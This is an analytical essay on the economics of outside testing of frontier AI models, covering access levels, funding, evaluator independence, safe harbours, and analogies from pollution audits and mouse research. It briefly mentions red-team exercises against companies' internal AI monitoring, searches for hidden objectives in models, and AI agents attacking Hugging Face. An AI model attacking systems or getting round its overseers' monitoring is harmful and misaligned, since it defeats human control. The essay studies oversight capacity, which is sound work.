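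Suppose the team has built its $1.2 million tools, and the developer then offers engagements that contribute $100,000 each instead of $300,000. If the tools have no other use, the team is better off accepting, because it would earn nothing from them by refusing. But a team that expected this offer would have needed a renewal chance above 92% to justify building the tools, and it probably wouldn't have built them. The developer can therefore lose too, because it ends up with less capable evaluators. Worse terms could also mean less time, a narrower question or heavier redactions.

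One standard remedy in economics is a long contract. Here, a written commitment to four engagements would cover the whole $1.2 million whatever happened afterwards. Transluce and OpenAI's plan for a second assessment is a small step in this direction. Another remedy is to make the investment useful elsewhere, for example through a common interface that several developers adopt. A third is to put both sides under one owner. In this case the developer would hire the testers, which would solve the investment problem but end the testers' independence.

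Developers have some reason to restrain themselves, because an outside evaluation is worth more to a company if people trust it, and dropping a team right after a critical report would damage that trust. This incentive only works if outsiders can see what happened. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can nearly dictate terms.

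### What a team keeps at each level

The risk of hold-up depends on what share of its investment a team can use elsewhere, which is separate from how much the team spends.

| Access | What the team builds | What it keeps if access ends | Main threat to the investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| API | Test questions, scoring software | Nearly everything | Account bans; leaked questions |
| Fine-tuning on the developer's servers | Training examples, control procedures | Most of it, if another developer also offers fine-tuning | The developer withdraws the feature |
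| White-box | Probes, software for reading and changing activations | Methods and general software, but seldom the probes themselves | No renewal; a new model with different internals |
| Embedded | Knowledge of the company's records, monitoring and staff | What people remember and may lawfully use | No renewal; confidentiality terms; staff leave |

White-box work is less financially risky than its cost suggests, because a team can write and test most of its software on open-weight models. If $900,000 of the $1.2 million goes on tools that also work on open models, and grants for research on those models cover that amount, a single engagement with the closed developer would be enough to pay for the remaining $300,000.

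Embedded work has the reverse effect. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which argues for this kind of access, describes evaluators as typically working in the developer's own offices. They can learn things there that nobody could learn from an API. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's argument that people acquire unwritten knowledge only through experience within the firm. But an evaluator that works on company-issued machines may leave with very little software. If the two people who did the work then take other jobs, the organisation could have no more capacity than it had before.

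### Account bans and safe harbours

At the API level, a team risks losing its account, though not its tools. A researcher who checks whether a model will help with a crime sends much the same prompts as a criminal would, and the developer's filters can't easily distinguish the two. Companies can also ban people whose findings they dislike. Gary Marcus and Reid Southen reported in 2024 that the image-generation company Midjourney banned Southen after he showed that its software could produce near-copies of film frames.

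Shayne Longpre and others argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that AI companies' terms of service and their enforcement discourage good-faith safety research. They proposed a legal safe harbour, under which a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules. They also proposed a technical safe harbour to protect researchers' accounts from suspension, for example by letting universities or other independent bodies vouch for researchers, or by giving researchers a fair appeal. They didn't think companies' own researcher programmes were an adequate substitute, partly because those programmes aren't independent of the companies' interests.

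*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and others, 2025) borrows more from computer security, where companies commonly invite outsiders to report flaws. It calls for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that cover a wide range of AI problems and protect the people who report them, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. Reports need to be shared because a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards may also work on another's. With a shared system, small teams could also report a flaw once instead of finding the right contact at each company.

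Companies seem to have taken up these ideas only in part. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still listed safe harbours among the steps policymakers and developers needed to take. They wanted the protection to depend on following established best practices and warned against creating a gap in liability. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber gives vetted security researchers less reason to worry that their prompts will look suspicious, but OpenAI chooses who gets in.

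A safe harbour would most help researchers who have no relationship with a developer. In the calculation, it would raise q for everyone with an account, including critics. It wouldn't help with deeper access, because the developer can decline to offer another engagement.

### What the developer gets out of it

The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessments can build confidence in a developer's safety claims, add independence of method and supply expertise the developer lacks. OpenAI similarly describes them as additional evidence for its claims about capabilities and safeguards. But the developer needs engineers to keep an unreleased model running for outsiders, risks a leak and may have to delay a release or explain an embarrassing finding.

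Most of these benefits come from being able to say that an outsider checked. A company gets some of that benefit even if it ignores the results, so its willingness to grant access is weak evidence that it will act on the findings.

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), a study from a research centre at Harvard, looked for public evidence that companies do act. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. These contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers then narrowed them down:

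- 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard according to developers' own published safety frameworks.
- 179 of these also met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.
- For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had documented publicly.

A response counted only if it was a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding. Only 25 findings received a response that met both conditions. The researchers also found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but had taken binding action in only one case.

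The 86% figure is an upper limit on how often companies ignored serious findings, and the true rate may be much lower. A company that quietly fixed a flaw, or mentioned the fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. Companies often have good reasons to keep security fixes vague, and a new model may make an old finding irrelevant before anyone writes about it. The study is much stronger evidence that outsiders can't tell what happened to most serious findings. Casper has argued for deeper audits in earlier work, but the study's definitions are clear enough for someone with other views to repeat the count.

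Developers' silence also makes it harder for evaluators to learn. A team that reports a weakness and hears nothing doesn't know whether the developer fixed it, disagreed with it or had already found it. The team can't correct its methods if it was wrong, or show a funder that its work made a difference if it was right. Developers could improve this with little effort by sending every evaluator a written response to each serious finding, even if parts of it stayed confidential. The study goes further and recommends formal procedures for remediation, verification and follow-up, based on oversight in other industries, including food, drugs, energy, transport and finance.

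### Who pays evaluators

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper presented at ICML, traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models. The companies had done 68% of them internally. The same outside evaluators appeared repeatedly across developers, and some had funding from a developer they helped to evaluate. The money came from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and was more concentrated than chance would explain. The paper covers only what evaluators and funders had disclosed, so it may have missed other ties.

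An evaluator can depend on a developer without taking a fee. METR says it accepts no payment from AI companies or their employees, other than some free computing power. But it has disclosed that this free computing power and its work with unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". NPR reports that METR works from a research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people involved in one of its projects had close personal relationships with such staff. METR deserves credit for disclosing its ties, since other evaluators may have similar ones and not disclose them.

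Some of these ties are hard to avoid. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, said that people with the right expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. Excluding everyone with a connection could leave a regulator with very few people who understand the technology.

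Philanthropic money reduces evaluators' dependence on developers but brings other pressures. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and has long taken catastrophic risks from AI seriously. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that evaluators have an incentive to look for dramatic new capabilities because frightening findings attract media attention. A funder that already worries about AI risk might create the same incentive.

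Leicht's suggested remedy is to separate testing from advocacy. Evaluators would become more like ordinary businesses, and government institutes, civil society groups and others with no stake in the industry would hire them and decide what they test. Who hires them matters because if AI companies did, evaluators might lose their reason to exaggerate dangers and gain a reason to play them down. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and they call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

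### What happened when factories stopped paying their auditors

The best experimental evidence on this question comes from factory pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors, who measured their pollution and reported to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took 473 factories in two industrial regions and randomly put about half under new rules for two years, with four changes:

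1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, and factories had to use the auditor they got.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
3. Independent experts returned unannounced to a random 20% of sites and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors whose figures had matched the repeat measurements more closely earned more.

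Under the old system, 29% of audits reported pollution within the legal limit when the true level was above it. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to do this. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from better auditors. The factories responded by cutting their air and water pollutants by 28%, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

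The experiment also shows how a payment system can shrink capacity. In a companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), Duflo and colleagues write that factories under the old system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($510) for an audit, while a thorough audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their auditing businesses because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit. The new system paid 45,000 rupees, and in both years more auditors wanted to take part than the researchers needed. Gujarat already had skilled auditors, but they had little reason to use their skills under the old system.

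A separate part of the experiment raised the number of government inspections from about 1.4 to 3.1 a year per factory. The regulator cited the inspected factories for more violations, but there was no significant rise in costly penalties or fall in pollution. These results were preliminary, and a modest effect remains possible. Giving outside evaluators more frequent access to AI models could likewise have little effect if their findings have no consequences for developers.

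### How far the Gujarat result carries over

An AI version might charge every frontier developer a levy, pay evaluators from the common fund and assign them to companies at random. An evaluator might then be very likely to have a developer to test next year but unlikely to get the same one, so tools that work across companies would be a much safer investment. The researchers in Gujarat gave auditing firms work in proportion to their number of certified teams. A similar rule for AI would reward evaluators for training more people.

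Repeat checks would be affordable. Brundage and colleagues give a range of $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit at their lowest assurance level. If a full repeat costs the same, repeating one audit in five would add an average of $60,000 to $120,000 per audit.

Other parts would be harder to copy. An inspector can return to the same chimney within days and measure the same pollutant. A second team can repeat a black-box test if the developer keeps the model available, but it can't easily repeat an interview or a search of internal records. Random assignment also requires interchangeable auditors, and perhaps only two or three teams can look for hidden objectives in a model's activations. The Gujarat regulator could also respond to a bad report by shutting a factory down or cutting off its electricity.

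Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. They introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much of the effect came from random assignment, the central fund or the repeat checks. An AI scheme that copied only the central fund might therefore achieve much less. Duflo and colleagues also suspect that the large, mostly nonprofit institutions that audit Gujarat's biggest polluters have less incentive to misreport because they care more about their reputations. Nonprofit AI evaluators may resemble those institutions more than the private auditors in the experiment, so we can't use the 29% figure to estimate how often they misreport.

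The experiment convinced the regulator to adopt random assignment and repeat checks in January 2015, according to 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. The regulator already had legal authority over both factories and auditors. For AI, the European Commission comes closest to having such authority, because it can choose its own experts and demand access for them. Elsewhere, developers would have to agree to give up their choice of evaluator.

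## Has outside testing capacity grown, and was access the cause?

Outside evaluators had much more money in 2026 than in 2024, but it is harder to show that they could do much more testing. METR, the testing company Vals AI and the model-ranking company LMArena announced about $261 million in new funding between them. Of the three, only METR has reported deep access to closed models, and it had attracted large donations before getting it.

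### What METR's $71 million means

CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) compares METR's $71 million in new commitments with its $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, which suggests a fivefold increase. Both figures come from METR. METR's *Updates* announced on 14 August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. Its 2024 tax filing, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, shows $13,603,035 in contributions and $8,234,524 in spending.

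Donors may take several years to pay the $71 million they have committed to METR. If they pay it over three years, METR will receive about $24 million a year, or 1.7 times its 2024 contributions.

The choice of starting year also makes the growth look larger. METR became a separate nonprofit in December 2023. Its net assets at the end of 2024 equaled its surplus for the year, $5.4 million, so it seems to have started 2024 with nothing on its own books. In October 2024, the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic funders, promised about $38 million to Canary, a joint project between METR and RAND. METR's share was about $17 million, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). The 2026 commitments are about four times that single grant.

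METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) said each of its three main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in all. Nine months later, METR had funding commitments of almost five times that total.

Hiring takes longer than raising money. METR had around 35 employees in August 2026, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, and two months later CNBC reported fewer than 50 full-time staff. At an assumed cost of $400,000 per person per year, $71 million would cover 35 people for about five years. Until METR hires more people, most of the new money adds to its financial security rather than its testing capacity.

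A count of published model tests understates METR's work in 2026. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine model evaluations in 2025 and two in 2026, up to 22 September. In 2026 METR also published two exercises aimed at defeating companies' internal monitoring, four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, its study of four companies and the Hugging Face investigation. These take more work than a standard test of a new model, and most of them need information from inside the company.

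METR also increased its security spending after two incidents in 2026. In March, attackers stole a key to its API account for public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes no one got any sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

### Companies that grew by testing outputs

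Vals AI tests how well models do the work of lawyers, bankers, engineers and doctors. Its chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, told CNBC that it had grown from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026. In August, Krishnan (2026) announced in *Series A* that the company had raised $40 million at a valuation of $400 million. He wrote that the team had tripled in six months and that revenue was eight times the total for 2025, though growth that fast often starts from a small base.

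Vals keeps its test questions private, runs models on them and scores the answers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have cited its results in the reports they publish with new models. This work needs a model's outputs but not its activations or training records.

LMArena raised more money with even less access. It ranks models using public feedback, and LMArena (2026) reported more than 5 million monthly users and 60 million conversations a month. It also sells evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. Four months after it launched that product in September 2025, customers were spending at an annual rate of more than $30 million, over twice what METR received in contributions in all of 2024.

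| | New funding | Main source | Access its work needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | $150 million (January 2026) | Venture investors | Model outputs |
| METR | About $71 million in commitments (February to August 2026) | Donors | From outputs to internal models, reasoning and monitoring systems |
| Vals AI | $40 million (August 2026) | Venture investors | Model outputs |

LMArena received 57% of the $261 million, METR 27% and Vals 15%. Andreessen Horowitz led Vals's funding round and took part in LMArena's. Apollo, Irregular, Transluce and SecureBio may have grown too, so these shares don't describe the whole field.

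LMArena and Vals show that an evaluator can grow quickly without deep access if businesses will pay for its results. But those businesses mostly want to know which model people prefer or which one does a job best. Such results are little evidence of whether a model would hide its actions from a monitor.

Still, commercial testing can lead to safety testing. Along with its new funding, Vals announced a benchmark on AI systems improving themselves, built with the cloud company CoreWeave, and a cyber benchmark built with academics. It already had the software and staff to run them. It may not keep them going if nobody buys the results.

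### Access, money or people?

Evaluators and their critics have long disagreed about what limits outside testing. In an early online discussion about Anthropic, one participant argued that the most urgent need was for widely respected organisations that could competently judge a company's safety claims. METR replied that it couldn't promise thorough tests for every leading developer at short notice, but that developers' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger obstacle.

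METR's argument was strongest for work that needs few people, such as reviewing a company's safety policy or placing one employee inside the company to observe. METR's early experience with GPT-4 supports this argument. Its predecessor tested several versions of the model but couldn't fine-tune it and never got the final version before release.

Beth Barnes, METR's founder, has since named two other limits. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, she wrote that fundraising held back recruitment to some degree, because AI companies' pay was rising so fast. By August 2026 she was telling Business Insider that METR could raise enough money but struggled to find people, even at salaries of up to $503,000. *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview from 金融界, reports that she would ideally have made the team many times larger, and that governments, companies and religious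 groups had asked METR for help.

These claims can all be true, because a shortage of any one resource can hold up a test. Suppose each test needs a developer's permission, $300,000 and four specialists who can't work on anything else at the same time. A group has permission for ten tests, $1.5 million and 12 specialists:

tests = the smallest of 10, 1.5 million ÷ 300,000 and 12 ÷ 4 = the smallest of 10, 5 and 3 = 3

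Permission for ten more tests would not increase the number run, but eight more specialists would raise it to five, at which point money would become the limit. METR's changing account of its own problems fits this pattern. In 2026 METR got more access and more money, which left the shortage of people as the obvious constraint.

METR may be unusual in being able to raise whatever money it needs, and other evaluators may still be short of funds. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem is "as always" money, because nobody has settled who will pay for the work.

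AI companies worsen the shortage of people by hiring potential critics. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, describes economists and philosophers leaving universities to join them. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much as a typical American professor in economics, philosophy or political science, but Hashim thinks access may attract these experts even more than pay. If so, restricting outside access also reduces outside capacity by forcing people who want to study the best models to join the companies that make them. An evaluator with employee-level access could offer recruits some of the same opportunity.

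METR's own hiring could have a similar effect on smaller evaluators. If METR recruits ten people from other safety groups, its growth adds no one to the field.

Testing is also getting harder. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that testing a whole system, or several AI agents working together, introduces many more sources of variation than testing one model. A team could double in size and still produce less reliable answers if it moved from testing chatbots to testing groups of agents.

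### What came before the money

Some of the best-known explanations for evaluators' growth came too late to account for the funding announced by mid-August 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | The Audacious Project commits about $17 million to METR |
| January 2026 | LMArena announces $150 million |
| February and March 2026 | METR studies internal models at four companies |
| March 2026 | METR reports on its attempt to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring |
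| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| August 2026 | Vals and METR announce their funding, a day apart; METR later publishes its Hugging Face investigation |
| September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI promise embedded evaluation; California passes two audit laws; six companies sign the White House Accord |
| After the Accord | Anthropic gives six METR researchers employee-level access |

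The Hugging Face attack can't explain most of the new money. It happened in mid-July, about five months into METR's six-month fundraising period. LMArena had raised its money half a year earlier. The attack could have brought METR some late pledges, and it probably did much more to increase demand afterwards. CNBC wrote in October that evaluators had been in a "relatively sleepy corner" of the industry only two months before.

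The timing fits METR's deeper access better. METR began studying the four companies' internal models around the start of the fundraising period. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) called the access "unprecedented", and potential donors could read the report while METR was still raising money. METR also planned to spend the money on evaluating monitoring systems, assessing companies' risks and investigating incidents, which usually require inside information.

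But donors had other reasons to fund METR. It was well known for measuring how long a task AI agents can complete, which needs only black-box access, and those measurements had become important in forecasts about AI. And the Audacious Project made its large commitment in 2024, when METR was mainly running short tests before models were released. Deep access may have helped METR raise more money, but METR was able to raise a lot without it.

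METR's newest access at Anthropic suggests that testing capacity can also lead to access. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't block their reports, but it can ask them to remove information in a few narrow categories, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture.

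Anthropic is creating three levels of outside assessment, and METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest. Evaluators at the middle level get less information but, like METR, can publish without approval. Those at the lowest level, including SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. METR already had a long record of working with Anthropic and had raised its money before it reached the highest level. If METR later grew faster than SecureBio, we would therefore not know whether the access caused the difference.

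### Demand from governments and law

Governments can create customers for evaluators, but most of the new American rules came after the August funding. In June 2025, the policy nonprofit Fathom proposed one model for these rules, in which a government would license private groups, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check whether AI companies meet safety criteria.

In July 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act), a federal bill that includes a provision on IVOs. Fathom helped draft the bill, and OpenAI has told one of the sponsors that it supports the IVO provision.

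California moved faster. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for IVOs, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic had supported both bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them the day Newsom signed them. CNBC reports that Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps towards using IVOs.

A lasting legal duty to commission outside tests would do more for capacity than a licence or a registry, which can help a company find an auditor but doesn't require it to hire one. Under the earlier investment calculation, a team needs to expect repeat work before it can justify expensive tools, and a legal duty could provide that work even if one developer stopped inviting the team back.

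The White House Accord creates much weaker demand. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the one-page document on 29 September. They pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities, check whether those systems follow human intentions, and work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, although President Trump called it "morally binding". CNBC notes that nobody has settled how to fund evaluators, what access they should have or whom they should report to.

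In Europe, demand created by law had already started to bring evaluators some income. Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises philanthropists, describes the EU AI Office as the first regulator with binding enforcement powers over frontier AI, which begin on 2 August 2026. METR has a contract to advise the office on assessing risks from loss of control, but this provides only a small part of its income. The EU's Code of Practice exempts companies that can't find a qualified evaluator, so a shortage of evaluators could also reduce the demand that would fund more of them.

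Investors may have expected stronger laws and acted early, but Krishnan's announcement gives other reasons for Vals's growth: developers want a credible way to show progress, businesses need to know whether AI is worth the cost, and governments need expertise. Only the last has much to do with public policy, and none depends on a legal duty to hire an outside tester.

### Government testers and shared tools

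Government institutes add testing capacity and can also pay others to build it. In February 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, chose Scale AI as the first outside company to evaluate models on its behalf. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reports that the tests would cover mathematics, reasoning and coding. A developer could have its model tested once and decide whether to share the results with safety institutes around the world.

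Scale argued that without private testers, governments would have to build their own infrastructure and still probably wouldn't meet demand. That may be right, but Scale mainly supplied data for training AI, so it had a commercial interest in the industry it would be testing.

In 2026 the US government gained early access to AI models before it had finished building a way to test them. An executive order of 2 June directed it to evaluate models' cyber abilities before release and provided for developers to give agencies up to 30 days of early access. Later that month, the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. Hashim, citing Axios, writes that one reason was to let the government finish its testing framework. This is one of the clearer cases of access, or at least the power to demand it, leading an outsider to build testing capacity. But unlike a government, a nonprofit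 can't fund that capacity from taxes or delay a release until it is ready.

Access, rather than expertise, limited the UK's AI Security Institute when it tested GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) calls the institute a trusted evaluator with "immense technical expertise", yet it couldn't properly test whether the final version of OpenAI's safeguards worked. More staff wouldn't have helped if it couldn't test that version. The case supports METR's earlier argument that a lack of access can hold back even capable evaluators.

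Public money also reaches private evaluators. METR lists the British institute among its supporters, alongside foundations and individual donors. Barnes had earlier written that METR was open to some donations from AI companies' employees, so it hasn't always refused them. A larger share of government funding would make METR less dependent on a few philanthropists, but a change of government could end that funding.

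Shared tools could help evaluators that have less money than METR. RAND (2024) promised that Canary would share its methods and software with other researchers, and that this would significantly lower the barrier to entry for newer organisations. Vals says it has published some of its testing software. A new group could use tools like these to test an open-weight model or any model with a public API, and spend its money on questions nobody else has asked. The best measure of success would be how many new groups run tests with the tools, since publishing code is easier than getting groups to use it.

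### Practising on open models

Open-weight models let evaluators build skills without waiting for permission. METR labels each evaluation on its list as either a partnership with a developer or having no company involvement. Of the 15 entries between March 2023 and 22 September 2026, 12 were partnerships. The other three, all from the first half of 2025, covered DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, and a group of DeepSeek and Qwen models.

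These tests show that METR can work without a developer's help, but not that it learned how by testing open models. It had begun testing GPT-4 and Claude almost two years earlier, so it probably developed its skills on closed models and later applied them to open ones, which is evidence that access helped build those skills.

White-box research has depended more on open models. The researchers who hid behaviours in Llama and those who trained the lie detectors did not need a developer's permission to read activations. They could also change the models, publish their code and let others repeat the work. An outside team that receives activations from a closed model for the first time can start with these researchers' methods.

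Researchers can learn only some of the skills they need from open models. They can practise finding a hidden objective in Llama, but not searching a company's reward records or asking its engineers why they turned off a monitor. Methods that work on a 70-billion-parameter model may also fail on a much larger one. And people who later get access to closed models may have developed some of their skills on open ones, which makes it easy to give that access too much credit.

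### What METR carried from Anthropic to OpenAI

The best evidence that access built lasting capacity comes from METR's tests of companies' internal monitoring. Its exercise at Anthropic, which it reported in March 2026, revealed several new weaknesses, as did the test it ran with Redwood Research at OpenAI that summer.

METR therefore took a method it had practised at Anthropic and used it at a second company, whose systems were presumably different. This is much more convincing evidence of increased capacity than a second test at Anthropic would have been. METR could hardly have learned the method through an API or from an open-weight model, because neither comes with a working company's monitoring system.

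The evidence is still thin, since there were only two exercises of three weeks each. METR found weaknesses both times, but that could mean the monitoring was weak rather than that METR had improved. A fairer test would give identical copies of a monitoring system to METR and to a team that had never worked inside a company, then compare how many serious weaknesses each found in a week. METR also can't use any skill it gained unless another company gives it access.

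METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, and this work may have built skill in a similar way. A reviewer who has read one report knows which claims lacked evidence and can check whether the next report supplies it. But that knowledge is mostly about Anthropic, and some of it would help little elsewhere.

### What cheaper access did for mouse research

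The closest causal evidence comes from biology. Intellectual property rights had restricted the use of certain genetically engineered mice. In the late 1990s, agreements with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made these mice cheaper for academics to use but left the terms for other engineered mice unchanged. *Of Mice and Academics* (Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues, 2016) used this difference to study how cheaper access affects research.

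The same team's working paper, by Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), explains the method. They linked each mouse to particular scientific papers and measured how later research using the mice changed after the agreements. They then compared that change with the change for mice that the agreements didn't cover:

effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

Here A is the amount of follow-on research on the mice that became cheaper, and B is the amount on the other mice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A rose from 10 papers a year to 16, while B rose from 10 to 12. The estimated effect is 6 − 2, or four papers a year. Subtracting the change in B removes growth that would have happened anyway, such as growth from a general rise in funding for mouse research.

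Follow-on research rose significantly, mainly because scientists explored more varied lines of work. Cheaper access also brought in researchers who were new to the mice. It didn't reduce the number of new engineered mice, which weakens the argument that people stop creating research tools if others can use them cheaply. In an early draft, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2008) argued that openness could even encourage more of the original research.

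The method assumes that research on both groups of mice would have grown at the same rate without the agreements. If the agreements covered mice that were about to become more popular anyway, the estimate is too high. The method still gives much stronger evidence than a comparison of two organisations, because it uses many mice and follows each group before and after the change.

The most relevant result for AI is that newcomers arrived and tried different things. It suggests that wider access could lead new researchers to ask questions that METR, Apollo and the developers haven't thought of, which matters because the same few evaluators keep appearing in the field. For example, a wider range of researchers would probably think of more kinds of lies to test Goyal, Cen and Ho's detectors on.

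However, the NIH agreements made access to the mice cheaper for academics in general, while developers usually choose a few evaluators and negotiate with each one. Embedding six people from METR inside Anthropic can't bring newcomers into the field in the same way. Safe harbours, a research API or open weights are closer to the NIH agreements, because someone could use them without already having a strong record.

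A mouse is also more like a copy of a model's weights than an account on a developer's server. Researchers can breed mice in their own laboratories and keep using them for years, whereas a developer can close an account overnight or retire the model. The agreements also removed one obstacle for academics who already had most of what they needed, including laboratories, salaries and grants. In the earlier example with 12 specialists, permission was not the limit, so easier access would have produced no extra tests.

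The study also measured research output rather than lasting capacity. An increase in papers on a mouse could come from teams that learned new skills or from teams that applied existing skills to a new animal. Researchers studying AI evaluators would have to measure these two effects separately.

### How to test whether access builds capacity

A developer with more qualified applicants than places could run a much better experiment by choosing among them at random. Suppose 60 teams apply for fine-tuning and white-box access, all pass the security checks, and the developer can take 30. A lottery would make the two groups similar on average before the programme starts, which Anthropic's choice of METR could not do. The 30 teams not selected could get access a year later.

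The experiment should also separate access from money. Funders could offer hiring grants to half the teams in each group, again by lottery:

| | No grant | Hiring grant |
|---|---|---|
| No new access | 15 teams | 15 teams |
| Deeper access | 15 teams | 15 teams |

If access works only when a team can also afford to hire, the group with both access and a grant should grow far more than the other three. If money matters and access doesn't, the two groups with grants should grow equally. If a programme gave every winner both, researchers couldn't tell which explanation was right.

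Sixty teams may be too many to hope for in a field of a few dozen organisations. Small numbers make it hard to detect anything but a very large effect. Suppose teams' staff growth over a year varies with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, and the experiment has n teams with access and n without. The standard error of the difference between them is:

50 × √(2/n)

With 15 teams in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 18 percentage points. The true difference would have to be about 2.8 times as large, or 51 points, to have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% significance level. The comparison would probably miss an effect that doubled growth from 20% a year to 40%.

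Recruiting individual researchers would help. With 100 people on each side and the same variation in the outcome, the experiment could detect a difference of about 20 points. Including university groups and independent researchers alongside established evaluators would also show whether access brings in newcomers, as access to the mice did.

The main outcome should be a test six months after the teams' access ends, rather than staff numbers or published reports. Every team, including those that never had access, would get the same open-weight model with several hidden faults and the same computing budget. They would have two weeks to find the faults with their own tools, and the graders wouldn't know which teams had won access in the lottery.
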